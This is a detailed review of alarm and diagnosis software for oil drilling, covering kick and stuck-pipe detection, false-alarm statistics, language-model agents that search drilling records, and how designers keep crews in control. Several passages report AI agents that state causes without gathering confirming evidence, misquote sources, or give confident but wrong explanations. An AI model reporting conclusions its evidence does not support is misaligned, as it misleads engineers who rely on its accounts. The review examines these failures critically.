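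In *Semi-Supervised Approach for Early Stuck Sign Detection in Drilling Operations*, Hernandez-Matamoros, Sugawara and colleagues (2023) tested models of this kind and found large errors before eight stuck-pipe incidents. They also noted that normal behaviour changes with the drill string and the rock. A large error therefore means that the readings are unfamiliar, but the pipe may not be about to stick.

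Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Early signs of stuck pipe detection based on Crossformer*, predicted seven readings, including hook load, torque and pump pressure, and added up the relative prediction errors to get a risk score. They set the alert threshold at about two standard deviations above the average score in normal drilling. If the scores follow a bell curve, as the researchers assumed, about 2.3% of scores in normal drilling would exceed it. At one reading every four seconds, that is nearly 500 a day. Many would be consecutive, so the driller would see fewer separate alerts, but the researchers do not give a count of false alarms per day.

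Cameras can also monitor the rock that drilling mud carries out of the well. The returning mud passes over shale shakers, vibrating screens that separate out the rock. A camera above them can track how much rock arrives and whether it includes cavings, pieces that fell from the wall of the hole rather than being cut by the bit. Rig workers can see this too, but they rarely watch the screens continuously. World Oil's *Aker BP expands deployment of AI-powered drilling surveillance technology* (2026) reports that the Norwegian operating company Aker BP has installed such a system on a second rig after a trial that reduced time spent circulating mud without drilling. The companies gave no figures for missed problems or false alarms. A camera can only record rock after it has travelled up the well, so a bed of cuttings that stays in the hole shows up only as a shortfall in the rock arriving.

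### Measuring an alarm and moving its threshold

Four measures describe how well an alarm works. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real events that trigger an alert. The false-alarm rate is how often the software raises an alert when nothing is wrong. Precision is the share of alerts that are real. Warning time is how long the alert comes before the event, or before the crew would otherwise have noticed it.

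A lower threshold gives earlier alerts and more false ones. The table shows an invented case in which the calculated gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 barrels, the software checks it once a minute, and a kick flows at half a barrel a minute.

| Alarm threshold | Normal checks above it | False readings in 1,000 hours | Time for the kick to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 barrels | 2.3% | about 1,370 | 8 minutes |
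| 6 barrels | 0.13% | about 80 | 12 minutes |
| 8 barrels | 0.003% | about 2 | 16 minutes |

Real errors don't follow a bell curve, because a mud transfer or a pump stop can move the level by many barrels at once. In *Spotting a False Alarm*, Nybø, Bjørkevoll and Rommetveit (2008) measured false alarms in about seven hours of drilling data from one Norwegian well. Their alarm was on whenever the calculated volume had changed by more than 3 barrels in 20 minutes. There was no kick, but without correction for normal changes the alarm was on 34% of the time. Correcting with a physical model of the flow raised this to 38%, and correcting with a neural network raised it to 57%. Using the network to predict only the physical model's remaining error lowered it to 28%. The researchers deliberately used an early, imprecise version of the physical model, so the result mainly shows that the two methods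 can correct each other.

The only way to reduce false alarms without losing warning time is to predict normal readings more accurately. Otherwise, fewer false alarms mean later warnings, and crews often accept that trade-off by widening the alarm limits. *Technological Transformation and Recent Advances in Early Kick Detection During Drilling Operations* (2026), a review, reports false-alarm rates of 30–50% for fixed thresholds in complex wells and says that these rates push crews to set broader thresholds.

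### Why most alerts can be false

Even a detector with a very low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts, because kicks are rare. Suppose a well has one kick per 1,000 hours of drilling, and the software checks once a minute and detects 95% of kicks. In 1,000 hours it makes 60,000 checks. If 0.1% of the normal checks produce an alert, there are about 60 false alerts for each kick, and

precision = 0.95 / (0.95 + 60) = 1.6%

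Fewer than two alerts in a hundred are real. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01% per check, there would be 6 false alerts per kick, and about 14% of alerts would be real. The driller would still be right to expect any given alert to be false, but acting on that expectation would be dangerous.

This calculation counts each false alert separately, but successive checks are correlated. A mud transfer may keep the level above the threshold for 20 minutes and produce 20 false alerts in a row. If all the false alerts came in runs of 20, then 60 of them would make only three episodes, and about one episode in four would be real. Repetition alone does not show that an alert is real, because a kick also produces a run of alerts as the gain stays above the threshold. Checking every minute also does not make a miss much less likely, because whatever hides the kick from one check will probably hide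 it from the next.

Figures from working rigs show the same problem. In Drilling Contractor's *Machine learning can reduce false alarms on rigs, well control incidents*, Sean Unrau of the supplier Pason Systems described 80,000 hours of data from rigs with its machine-learning alarm system. The system detected all 33 kicks before the gain exceeded 2.5 barrels, and it gave less than one false kick alarm every five hours. One every five hours would be 16,000 false alarms, or nearly 500 for every kick. The true number may be much lower, but even with a tenth as many false alarms, only about 2% of all kick alarms would be real.

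### Dismissed alerts and misleading silence

Fraser and colleagues noted that individual crews often choose the alarm settings, and that repeated false alarms can lead a crew to ignore a real one. Doubts about the pump-stroke count had also delayed responses to real kicks, which let the influxes grow larger.

Checking an alert does not always show whether it is real. The usual method is a flow check, in which the crew stops the pumps and watches whether the well keeps flowing. The Energy Institute's *Influx observed while drilling an offshore gas development well* describes two such checks, with gains of 0.9 barrels in 15 minutes and 1.2 barrels in 25 minutes. The crew judged the well static both times because the flow seemed to be decreasing. After more drilling, a longer check showed a gain of 3.5 barrels in 55 minutes, and the crew shut in the well. The average flow was about 0.05 to 0.06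 barrels a minute in all three checks.

A system that rarely raises alerts carries the opposite risk, which psychologists call complacency. In the better of the two cases above, the driller would see an alert about once every 144 hours, or twelve 12-hour shifts. When there was no alert, there would nearly always be no kick, so the driller could come to treat silence as proof of safety, but the system would still miss one kick in twenty. Fraser and colleagues knew of crews who had relied completely on flow meters and ignored the tank readings, "with serious consequences".

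Several things can keep an alarm silent during a real event. Gas may dissolve in oil-based mud and add little volume until it nears the surface. Mud may be escaping into one layer of rock while fluid enters from another, so the volume in the tanks barely changes. The sensor may have failed, or the software may have misidentified what the rig is doing and applied the wrong limits.

Learned models can also fail without warning in conditions they were not trained for. A classifier trained on past kicks must assign every new pattern to an existing category, so it may label an unfamiliar kick as normal. A model trained on normal drilling is more likely to flag an unfamiliar pattern, but it can miss a kick that resembles an ordinary pump stop. *Technological Transformation and Recent Advances in Early Kick Detection During Drilling Operations* describes models for mud losses that performed well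 in China's Sichuan Basin but often failed badly in Middle Eastern limestone. Software that adapts its thresholds to recent data may also treat a slow, day-long rise in friction in the hole as normal and never raise an alert.

### What detection studies have measured

Tarr (2016), in *Next Generation Kick Detection during Connections*, tested Shell's detection software on records from 11 wells, each with one event. Engineers had labelled four events as verified influxes, four as suspected and three as possible. The detection score counts only the verified influxes, so it does not show how the software handled the doubtful cases, where a crew most needs help. The slowest confirmed alarm took 263 seconds, slightly more than the project's limit of 240. Tarr also reported two occasions when engineers in an onshore centre warned a rig after an alert and the crew found no flow.

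Researchers from the Brazilian company Petrobras and several universities trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reproduce normal readings. According to JPT's *Autoencoders for Early Kick Detection*, it detected both real kicks in the data. But a detector that catches only half of all kicks would have a one-in-four chance of catching both. The warnings came about 100 minutes before the operational reports of the kicks. A crew may notice a kick well before anyone reports it, so the software's lead over the driller may have been much shorter.

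*Stuck Pipe Prediction Using Automated Real-Time Modeling and Data Analysis* used four old wells to test the method of comparing readings with a friction model, and reported no false alerts. The table compares these results with others.

| Study | Data | Events | False alerts | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarr, kicks at connections | 11 wells, 1,362 normal pump stops | 4 of 4 verified kicks | 7, or 1 per 195 pump stops | Confirmed alarm after 84–263 seconds |
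| JPT, Petrobras autoencoder | 8 offshore operations, 730 hours | 2 of 2 kicks | 31% fewer than in the historical record | About 100 minutes before the report |
| Drilling Contractor, Pason alarm | 80,000 hours | 33 of 33 kicks | Fewer than 4.8 a day | Before a gain of 2.5 barrels |
| *Stuck Pipe Prediction Using Automated Real-Time Modeling and Data Analysis* | 4 wells | 4 stuck pipes, 2 near misses | None | 38 minutes on average |
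| Cao and colleagues | 3 Volve records with stuck pipe | 3 stuck pipes | No daily count | Included 4.67 and 23.6 minutes |

The warning times are not comparable. Cao and colleagues count any stretch of data above the threshold just before the pipe stuck as an early sign, so lowering the threshold lengthens the warning. They also removed unsuitable stretches of data by hand, which nobody can do on a live rig. JPT's *Wellbore Tubulars 2025* (2025) describes a larger test, in which a model trained on 19 wells detected the stuck-pipe incidents in 22 others up to two hours ahead. Two hours would give a crew time to act, but the warning would be of little use if it also appeared on most days when the pipe stayed free.

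In an experiment, researchers can know exactly when a kick starts. *Kick-prediction framework predicts offshore loss of well control* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2026) describes a test in which a team from Louisiana State University and two companies injected gas into a 5,163-foot well. The team combined a statistical detector, a physical model and a fibre-optic cable that tracked the gas. The physical model alone detected the influx 10 minutes after injection began but later raised several false alarms. The combined system eliminated most of these, and it missed no kicks in 19 further scenarios drawn from earlier experiments and a simulator. This is good evidence that independent measurements help, though most wells have no such cable.

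Many papers report only accuracy, the share of all readings that the software classifies correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare events. The review cited above describes historical drilling data as 99.9% normal, and on such data a program that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate. The same review reports 91% accuracy for software that looks for kicks in video from the seabed. If that software misread 9% of normal frames and examined one frame a second, it would produce more than 300 false readings an hour.

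Precision measured in a test can mislead too, because it depends on how many kicks the researchers included. *Machine learning for deepwater drilling* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.92 on data from a pilot-scale rig, with a delay of 2 to 7 seconds. If half the test samples were kicks, these scores would mean false alerts on about 7% of the normal samples. At one check a minute, a driller would get about four false alerts an hour. Oil & Gas Journal's *ML, hybrid risk models predict stuck pipe* gives 88% true and 12% false warnings for four wells in Utah, but these percentages don't show how many events such a system would miss.

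### Making alerts easier to judge

Suppliers have tried to fit alarm thresholds to the work in progress, with wider limits for a pump stop than for steady drilling. *Adaptive Real-Time Machine Learning-Based Alarm System for Influx and Loss Detection* (Unrau and Torrione, 2017) describes a system that also displays the range in which it expects flow and tank volume to stay. A driller can then see that the system is running even when no alarm sounds, and can notice a reading drifting towards the edge of the range. This is a sensible way to keep a silent alarm from misleading the driller, but it works only if the driller looks at the display. Letting the crew adjust the limits helps with an unusual well, but a crew tired of false alarms can widen them until the alarm is nearly useless.

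Grouping alerts reduces interruptions. The Louisiana system has three alert levels (advisory, warning and action) and combines several signals before raising an alert. Liou's *Chevron renovates critical well control display to avoid information overload* reports that crews consulted by Chevron had asked for something simpler. All their alarms sounded the same, so the company gave a distinct alarm to each of three kick signs: a change in tank volume, flow with the pumps off, and rising flow during drilling. Grouped alerts can still be false, and crews may mistake a real kick that begins during a run of false alerts for another false alert.

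If the software displays its evidence, the driller can check it. According to SPE, Shell's software opens a window with the flow pattern of the previous five connections, so the driller can see how the latest one differs. This suits the way drillers work, because they have to interpret each change against a mental picture of the well, as Roberts, Flin and Cleland found in their task analysis, *How to recognise a kick* (2016). But the comparison can mislead if the crew stopped the pumps differently this time, or if the earlier connections already included a small influx.

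The evidence on the screen also usually comes from the same sensors that triggered the alert. The Louisiana system displays a banner and switches to more conservative thresholds when a data channel is missing or late. A flow meter that has drifted out of calibration still sends its data on time, so the driller would need a separate measurement, such as the level in the tanks, to discover the error.

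## Automated diagnosis: software that explains why a problem occurred

When an alarm sounds for falling pump pressure, the driller's next step depends on the suspected cause. Drillers switch to another pump if they suspect a worn one, but stop drilling and prepare to close the well if they suspect a kick. Some diagnostic software runs during drilling, when the crew may have only minutes to decide, and some helps an engineer review the well weeks or months later.

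After software detects an abnormal reading, it may classify the event with a label, such as "washout", or explain what caused it. An explanation might be that vibration cracked the pipe and mud then eroded the crack into a leak. The label is enough to decide which pipe to replace, but an engineer needs the explanation to keep the next pipe from leaking. Software sold for root-cause analysis may supply only the label.

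### How software arrives at a cause

Engineers can write rules for how each fault changes the readings and have software look for a match. A fault tree arranges these rules as branches leading from a symptom back to its possible causes. Owings's 1984 patent, *Pressure loss identifying apparatus and method for a drilling mud system*, gave rules for three faults. If pressure fell while pump speed, pump flow and return flow all rose, a sign on the driller's console would indicate a washout. Other combinations would indicate a pump failure or a surface leak.

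Anyone can check these rules, but they do not include a kick among the possible causes. A kick can also lower pump pressure and raise return flow, and if the pumps sped up in response to the lower pressure, the sign would indicate a washout. Rules are still in commercial use; the software firm ESSS offers a diagnostic module for drilling based on rules and flowcharts.

A physical model calculates how much each fault would change the readings. An engineer can simulate a leak at 2,000 metres and compare the simulated pressure drop with the measured one. Drilling Metrics' *drillstring washout vs mud pump failure* lists the inputs for this calculation, including the flow rate, the properties of the mud, the dimensions of the pipe and hole, and the nozzle area of the bit. An error in any of these inputs can look like a fault in the well.

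Statistical methods estimate how strongly the evidence supports each cause. JPT's *An Artificial Intelligence Belief System Reduces Nonproductive Time* describes a 2018 Bayesian network that links each possible event to its typical signs and gives every link a probability. The network calculates a "belief" between 0% and 100% for each event. The developers' settings limited the belief for a washout to 80%, even when every sign was present. The highest possible belief for a pump failure was 93%. A belief of 80% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that eight in ten such alerts turn out to be washouts.

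Washouts and pump failures share most of their signs, so the system added together its degrees of belief in each and sent a single alert. An engineer then examined the trends to decide which had occurred. According to JPT, this roughly halved the number of false alarms.

Another approach is to look for similar events in the past. *A Real-Time Decision Support System for High Cost Oil-Well Drilling Operations* (Gundersen, Sørmo and colleagues, 2012) describes DrillEdge, which Verdande Technology developed from research at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. A Norwegian research programme and the oil company Statoil funded a pilot from 2006, and the first customer version followed in 2009. By 2012 the software was monitoring about 30 wells at once.

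The developers first tried to train machine-learning models to predict problems directly, but serious incidents were too rare. They switched to small programs that detect symptoms experts recognise, such as high resistance when the crew pulls the string. DrillEdge compares the pattern of symptoms and the well's rock, mud, equipment and shape with a library of past incidents, and displays every case that is at least 50% similar. The user can open a case and read what the crew did and what an expert later thought they should have done.

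DrillEdge deliberately gives no diagnosis of its own. Gundersen and colleagues found that this made the software seem less of a threat to its users' expertise. This design also lets users see that one set of symptoms matches incidents with different causes. In a blind test on old records from Latin America, the software recognised stuck-pipe incidents 6 to 8 hours ahead, but the developers did not report how many incidents there were or how often it matched a case wrongly. Baker Hughes built a monitoring service on DrillEdge. The Driller reported that engineers in this service investigated and validated the matches before deciding what to do.

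The newest method uses a language-model agent, which is a language model that can run other programs and use their results to choose its next step. Some agents search reports and measurements for the cause of a problem, while SLB's *GenAI Agents in Drilling Process Orchestration* describes one that plans drilling steps.

### A worked example: pump pressure falls at a constant pump rate

In *Washout Drill Pipe Experience*, a rig crew recounts how pump pressure fell gradually from 4,100 to 3,600 psi while the pump rate stayed at 800 gallons a minute and the mud did not change. At least four problems could cause this: a leak in the drill string, a failing pump, a kick, or a lost bit nozzle, which leaves a wider opening for the mud. Pressure rises roughly with the square of the flow, so the whole fall could be explained by a pump delivering 6% less mud, or 50 gallons a minute less. A rate calculated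 from pump strokes would not show this shortfall.

The table shows which measurements separate each pair.

| Pair | Measurement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Leak or failing pump | Flow out of the well; change of pumps | Flow out holds steady with a leak and falls with a failing pump. A sound pump restores the pressure only if the old pump was at fault. |
| Leak or lost nozzle | Speed of the fall; signal from the measuring tool near the bit | A leak usually grows over minutes and weakens the signal if it is above the tool. A lost nozzle causes a sudden drop. |
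| Leak or kick | Flow with the pumps off; tank level | The well keeps flowing and the tanks gain mud only in a kick. |
| Failing pump or lost nozzle | Flow out; change of pumps | Flow out falls only with a failing pump. |
| Failing pump or kick | Flow out; tank level | Flow out falls with a failing pump and rises in a kick. |
| Lost nozzle or kick | Flow with the pumps off; tank level | The well keeps flowing only in a kick. |

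For a leak, *washouts in drillstrings* (2019) gives a typical pressure drop of 100 to 300 psi over 5 to 15 minutes. All these measurements can mislead. A paddle like the one Cayeux tested might not register a shortfall of 50 gallons (about 190 litres) a minute. A leak below the measuring tool doesn't change the tool's signal, and a faulty pressure gauge can give the same readings as any of the four causes. A sharp drop in both string weight and pressure probably means that equipment in the hole has broken, according to *Application of Machine Learning to accidents detection at directional drilling* (2019).

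*Washout Drill Pipe Experience* describes a crew that changed pumps but did not restore the pressure. They stopped rotating because a leaking pipe can snap. They then closed a valve at the top of the string and held 5,000 psi on the surface equipment for five minutes, which ruled out a surface leak. The signal from the measuring tool had weakened, so they concluded that the leak was above the tool and decided to pull the pipe.

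The change of pumps and the surface test would have given the same results in a kick. A kick large enough to lower the pressure by 500 psi would normally show in the tank level. For a fall that large in an 8.5-inch vertical hole with 5-inch pipe and mud of 1,200 kilograms per cubic metre, gas would have to fill about 290 metres of the annulus, a gain of about 44 barrels. But a fall of 100 psi would take only about 9 barrels, slightly less than the smallest gain that Fraser and colleagues considered reliably detectable, so a small kick can look just like the start of a leak.

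The crew should therefore stop the pumps and check for flow before settling on the most likely cause. Pulling the pipe to find a leak could make a kick worse. If the check takes 15 minutes, it costs $1,500 in rig time at the average offshore day rate of $144,000 that Gundersen and colleagues cite for 2012. If mistaking a kick for a leak costs $1 million on average, an invented but modest figure, the check is worth its cost whenever the chance of a kick is above 0.15%. Software that ranks causes only by probability would put the kick last and might never suggest the check.

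A well that appears static may still be unsafe, as the two misjudged flow checks in the Energy Institute's case showed. Two causes can also be present at once. A failing pump lowers the well pressure, which can let a kick begin. Software could then correctly identify the pump failure but miss the kick, which is more dangerous.

### TADI, an agent that searches drilling records

*TADI* (Tool-Augmented Drilling Intelligence; Lu, 2026) describes a language-model agent that answers questions about the Volve field in Norway. The agent draws on 1,759 daily drilling reports, selected drilling measurements, production records and geological data. Lu put these into a database of 12 tables with 65,447 rows, and indexed 36,709 passages so that the agent can search them by meaning. A search for "stuck pipe" can therefore find a report that mentions only a "tight hole".

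The language model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, reaches the records through twelve tools.

| Group | Tools |
|---|---|
| Data access | Database query; search of the reports by meaning |
| Well analysis | Well overview; drilling phases; time and efficiency; comparison of two wells |
| Cross-reference | Equipment near the bit; operational problems; field rankings; rock at a given depth |
| Evidence | Plot of depth against time; text of the daily reports |

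The model starts with the question and 168 lines of instructions, in which Lu suggests an order of tools for each of six kinds of question. For a question about operational problems, the suggested order is the problem-finding tool, then the report text, then a database query. Lu therefore made much of the choice of tools in advance, but the model still picks each tool and fills in details such as the well and the dates. After reading each result, it picks another tool or writes its answer, with a limit of ten rounds.

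In one of Lu's three case studies, the agent divided well 15/9-F-11 T2 into drilling phases and quoted a daily report for each. It placed the start of the 8.5-inch section at 2,907 metres. But according to the report it quoted, the crew ran the 8.5-inch bit to the bottom at 2,577 metres and drilled to 2,907 metres that day. The agent appears to have taken the depth at the end of the day as the start of the section, an error of 330 metres. A reader who checked only that the answer had a source would miss this error.

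In another case study, the agent was asked about problems in the same well and their likely causes, and it called two tools. The problem-finding tool labelled 119 of 493 activities as problems, including 49 equipment repairs. The agent singled out a bearing failure in the hoisting equipment, recorded at a depth of 454 metres, and quoted the daily report of it. It repeated the crew's explanation instead of working out its own, and it did not say why the bearing failed.

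The agent also compared average mud density, which was 1.323 grams per cubic centimetre on problem days and 1.336 on normal days. Lu treats this difference as ruling out mud weight as a main contributor. The evidence is weak because the problem days included repairs and weather delays that mud weight could not have caused, so an effect on a few incidents of tight hole could disappear in the average.

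It is also unclear how many daily summaries the model received. Lu reports that one call returned 53, but describes the tool as limited to 15 per call. If the limit applied, the model received fewer than a third of them.

In the remaining case study, Lu describes how the agent compares the drilling phases of two wells. The agent gave its conclusions medium confidence for the well with 17 reports and high confidence for the well with 98. Its instructions base confidence mainly on the number and variety of records, so a wrong explanation can get a high rating if the well has many reports.

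Lu proposes a score for how well an answer cites its evidence:

score = (measurement + quotation + sections present/6) / 3

The measurement term is 1 if the answer contains a number with a drilling unit, and the quotation term is 1 if it quotes a named and dated report. An answer can score a perfect 1 while naming the wrong cause. Lu acknowledges that the score cannot replace human judgement of correctness.

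Lu describes five ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to find out how much each contributes, but did not run them. They include an agent with only database queries, one without the drilling instructions and one without the requirement to quote reports. The effects in the results table, such as "severe" and "moderate", are what Lu expected. Lu also did not run the comparison with a language model that has no tools, so those results are expectations too. Lu wrote 130 test questions but left their scoring by human experts to future work. The claim that well-designed tools matter more than the size of the model is plausible but untested.

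Lu does not compare any diagnosis with an independently established cause, such as the result of a pipe inspection. The 95 automated tests check that the software reads files and runs its tools properly. TADI shows that a small language model can assemble a well's records quickly, which would help an engineer who otherwise reads 60 reports for a 60-day well. It does not measure how often the agent's explanations are right.

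### Commercial assistants and tests of other agents

Suppliers already offer such assistants for live wells. *RTOC brings together multiple AI platforms to make data-driven predictions, recommendations* (Whitfield, 2026) describes a visit to a real-time operations centre in Texas, run by DRAAS Command, which was monitoring two land rigs. One program flags signs of stuck pipe or a washout, and a language-model assistant called AI SME recommends a response. Staff can also ask the assistant what led to a stuck-pipe incident in a nearby well. They may reject its recommendations, and they call the rig themselves. The article gives no figures for wrong diagnoses.

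*PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 1,200 questions about petroleum engineering. On drilling, GPT-5.4 scored 7.76 out of 10 for short written answers but got only 30 of 100 multiple-choice questions right. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, got 65. Two other language models graded the written answers and gave all eight models higher marks than the reference answers written by people. How well a model wrote was therefore a poor guide to whether its facts were right.

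Researchers have tested automated diagnosis mainly outside drilling. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. On average, the models identified the fault in 65% of cases. Their accuracy rose to 77% when they also received the answer of a simple statistical classifier, but the classifier alone scored 83%.

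The main reason was that the models often ignored correct advice. In the 295 cases where the model was initially wrong and the classifier was right, the final answer stayed wrong 140 times. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted the correction in these cases. Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always did, but when the classifier was wrong, it also gave up three quarters of its own correct answers. Kim ran the main test at a low reasoning setting. A higher setting improved the models' own diagnoses by about five points but did not clearly close the gap with the classifier.

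*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents diagnosing problems in cloud computing had gathered the evidence for their conclusions. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33% of cases on one test system and 29% on the other. *TraceBench* (2026) tested agents on simulated time series. The model gpt-5.5 was the most accurate, but accuracy generally fell as the data became noisier, and the paper warns against treating the results as evidence of readiness for industrial use. *TriCalRAG* (2026) asks models for a root cause but does not score it automatically. None of these tests used live drilling data, and newer models may do better.

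### How a plausible diagnosis can be wrong

A language model can write a convincing but physically impossible explanation. Suppose an assistant attributes a rising tank level to a leak in the drill string. The leak changes the mud's route back to the surface but not its volume, so it cannot raise the tank level. An experienced driller would see this at once, but might miss it when tired and reading a fluent paragraph.

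Explanations that are physically possible may still mistake correlation for cause. Lu reports that drilling averaged 14.4 metres per hour on days with equipment repairs and 22.1 over the whole well, and treats the difference as the effect of the repairs. But hard rock could both slow the drilling and break equipment, or the repairs could have happened during slower sections. To tell whether the repairs slowed the drilling, an engineer would have to compare days with and without repairs in the same rock and hole size.

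Daily reports can also be wrong, because crews often write them before anyone has inspected the equipment. A report may record a "pump problem" that later turns out to be a leak. At Macondo in 2010, the crew accepted a mistaken explanation for an abnormal pressure test before the blowout. If several reports repeat a mistaken first guess, an AI agent may treat them as independent evidence for it. A library of past cases can spread the same error to other wells, which is a good reason for the peer review that DrillEdge's cases usually received.

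Early commitment to one hypothesis affects language models as well as people. When Kim told the models to weigh their own reading of the evidence against the classifier's answer, they missed 55% of the available corrections. When Kim also showed them their earlier diagnosis, they missed 73%. An assistant whose first answer stays in the conversation could become harder to correct as new readings arrive.

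The records also limit which causes the software can find. The drilling measurements that Lu lists for TADI do not include pump pressure or return flow, so the agent could not have worked through the example above. Its problem-finding tool relies partly on keywords and can misclassify "kick off", which means starting to steer the well, as a kick. Causes that crews seldom write down, such as faults in the automation itself, will rarely appear in its answers.

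Engineers may lose the skill to notice these errors if software does the investigating. A junior engineer who reads 60 daily reports learns to recognize signs of trouble before anyone has diagnosed it, but a summary gives only the final explanation. This concern is reasonable, though none of the studies above measured it.

Responsibility can also become unclear. The supplier's centre may propose a washout as the cause, the rig crew may replace a joint of pipe, and the operating company may receive the report. Unless one person is responsible for closing the case, the proposed cause can become the official one without anyone confirming it.

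### What the safeguards can and cannot do

The time available to check a diagnosis determines which safeguards are useful. During drilling, the crew has to make the well safe before the cause is certain, so a live assistant should first propose the check that would rule out the most dangerous explanation, and its diagnosis should remain provisional. In a review after the event, an engineer has time to inspect the pipe, test the sensors and interview the crew, and so has little excuse for accepting the first plausible answer.

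One remedy is to leave the calculations and diagnosis to separate engineering software and use the language model only for the wording. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested this on 260 simulated faults in industrial equipment. Conventional detectors identified 90% of the causes, while four small, older language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and two versions of Qwen2.5) identified 47 to 59% from the same evidence. When the models only had to explain the detectors' decision, nearly all their explanations passed automatic checks on the stated cause, the numbers and the recommended next step.

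This division of work does not correct the detectors' errors. The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 cases, and in those cases every explanation that passed the checks repeated the mistake in clear language. Separate software can also fail to narrow the diagnosis to one cause. In the pump example, it would reject a leak as the reason for a rising tank level, but either a leak or a 6% loss of pump delivery could explain the 500 psi pressure drop.

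Fixed checks on an AI agent's actions can prevent more shutdowns than review by a second language model. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested agents on 20 fault scenarios in a simulated chemical plant. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B and no checks, 13 scenarios ended in a plant shutdown. Fixed checks on whether an action had supporting evidence and followed procedure reduced this to 7. When another language model judged the actions, there were 15 shutdowns. The three other models, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had 5 to 8 shutdowns with checks in place. *ADMITBench* (2026) proposes similar checks for industrial advice, including whether the advice reflects an understanding of the hazard.

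Readers can verify an answer if they open the links to its source records. The 330-metre error in TADI's answer was visible in the quotation beside it. Automatic checks are weaker because they can pass an explanation that quotes a real number but misstates what it measures. Two explanations that passed Klymenko's checks said a sensor value had been stuck for 40 seconds, but that was the time the detector took to reach a result.

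A ranked list of causes helps if it includes the evidence against each one. In the pump example, the entry for a failing pump should note that changing pumps did not restore the pressure. The list also needs to mark the cause that the crew must exclude first, whatever its probability. Otherwise, the ranking can encourage the crew to act on the top-ranked cause.

Software should also be able to report that it cannot determine the cause. Klymenko's detectors had an "undetermined" category for this. But when Mistral 7B had to diagnose faults from the raw readings, it answered "undetermined" in 190 of 260 cases, which would be of little use to a crew. One explanation also described an undetermined case as a sensor problem. The category is most useful when the software names the missing measurement that would identify the cause. During drilling, an undetermined cause still calls for a flow check.

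For serious events, people need evidence that does not come from the software. NOV's *Twist-off Avoided with Early Washout Detection* (2025) describes a well in the Delaware Basin, in Texas or New Mexico, where the software's washout belief rose to 0.77 as pump pressure fell by about 300 psi. The drill site manager had the crew pull the pipe, and an inspection found a leak at a connection 766 feet down. This is a supplier's account of a success, but the inspection established the cause independently. The operating company could require an independent finding like this before anyone closes a serious case, and name the engineer who signs it. If the inspection contradicts the software, that engineer should correct the record so that later searches do not return the wrong cause.

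## How the systems are designed to keep people in control

A driller deciding whether to raise the pump rate has to act sooner than an engineer reviewing a damaged pipe, who can wait for an inspection before accepting the software's explanation. Designers therefore spread human control over several steps. Engineers set limits before drilling starts. During drilling, the software recommends a setting, ideally with its reason and uncertainty, and the driller accepts or rejects it. The crew and the software then monitor the result. If the well responds badly or the software fails, the system falls back to a holding state and hands control of the machines to the driller.

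### Limits set before drilling

A safe operating envelope is the range of commands the rig's machines can carry out without pushing the well or the drill string past a limit. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), from the Norwegian research institute NORCE, describes a system with envelopes for pump rate, rate of penetration (ROP) and the speed at which the string moves up or down. The system combines physical models with statistical methods and recalculates the limits continuously. If either the driller or the automation sets a pump rate above the maximum, the system reduces it to the maximum.

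Suppose a hypothetical well is 3,000 metres deep, with mud of 1,200 kilograms per cubic metre and rock that fractures at 38 megapascals. The weight of the mud exerts 35.3 megapascals, which leaves 2.7 for friction. If friction is 1.5 megapascals at 2,000 litres a minute and rises with the square of the flow, the highest safe pump rate is about 2,700 litres a minute. Cuttings that raise the average density to 1,220 would lower that limit to about 2,400. But if the engineers had mistakenly set the fracture pressure at 39 megapascals, the software would allow about 2,900 with the same cuttings, which is enough to crack the rock.

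The envelope also limits how fast a setting can change. Drilling mud thickens into a gel when it stands still, and restarting the pumps too quickly causes a surge of pressure. NORCE's software therefore imposes a minimum wait after the first increase in flow. It also limits how fast the pumps can slow down, because a sudden drop in flow can draw fluid into the well.

*Adaptive automation facilitates efficient, safe tripping operations*, by Chmela, Gibson and colleagues, describes this approach from the point of view of its supplier, Sekal. The driller works as usual, and the system limits a command only when it would take the well pressure outside its safe range. This keeps the driller in practice, but the screen has to show when a limit is active. A driller who asks for 2,700 litres a minute and unknowingly gets 2,400 could mistake the lower pump pressure for a leak. According to the Norwegian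 research centre DigiWells, every floating rig on the Norwegian shelf was due to get such a system.

Some in the industry expect people to make more of their decisions at this early stage. Drilling Contractor reported that one speaker at a panel in August 2026 said staff increasingly discuss whether automation should behave aggressively or conservatively. Whoever chooses that setting takes over part of the driller's judgement, perhaps days before the shift begins.

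### Reasons, uncertainty and the approval button

New automation often starts in what suppliers call advisory mode, according to JPT's *Drilling automation delivers more gas in less time at Fenix project*. In the well above, a useful recommendation might be to pump 2,200 litres a minute to clear cuttings, with an expected pressure of 37.5 to 37.9 megapascals against a limit of 38. If the screen showed only the middle value, 37.7, the driller would not know that the pressure might come within 0.1 megapascals of the limit.

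The risk-assessment company DNV reviewed these design questions for Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator. Its report, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes explainability from transparency. Explainability means showing the user which factors and reasoning led to a result, and transparency means showing what the system is doing now and what it is set to do next. A driller with seconds to act mostly needs transparency, while an engineer deciding whether to keep using the software needs explanations.

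NORCE researchers make a similar division in "A technical perspective to human oversight in complex drilling automation systems", which Havtil summarised in 2026 with comments from co-author Rodica Mihai. People who operate the system need to know how uncertain it is and what it is doing. People in supervisory roles need to understand its limitations and, if several systems are running, which ones depend on the others. The researchers want to limit the information so that it improves situation awareness. This is hard because a designer who simplifies the screen may remove a reading that would have exposed an error.

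An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. Markussen and colleagues warn that the realistic language of large language models may make people more inclined to agree with advice than to check it.

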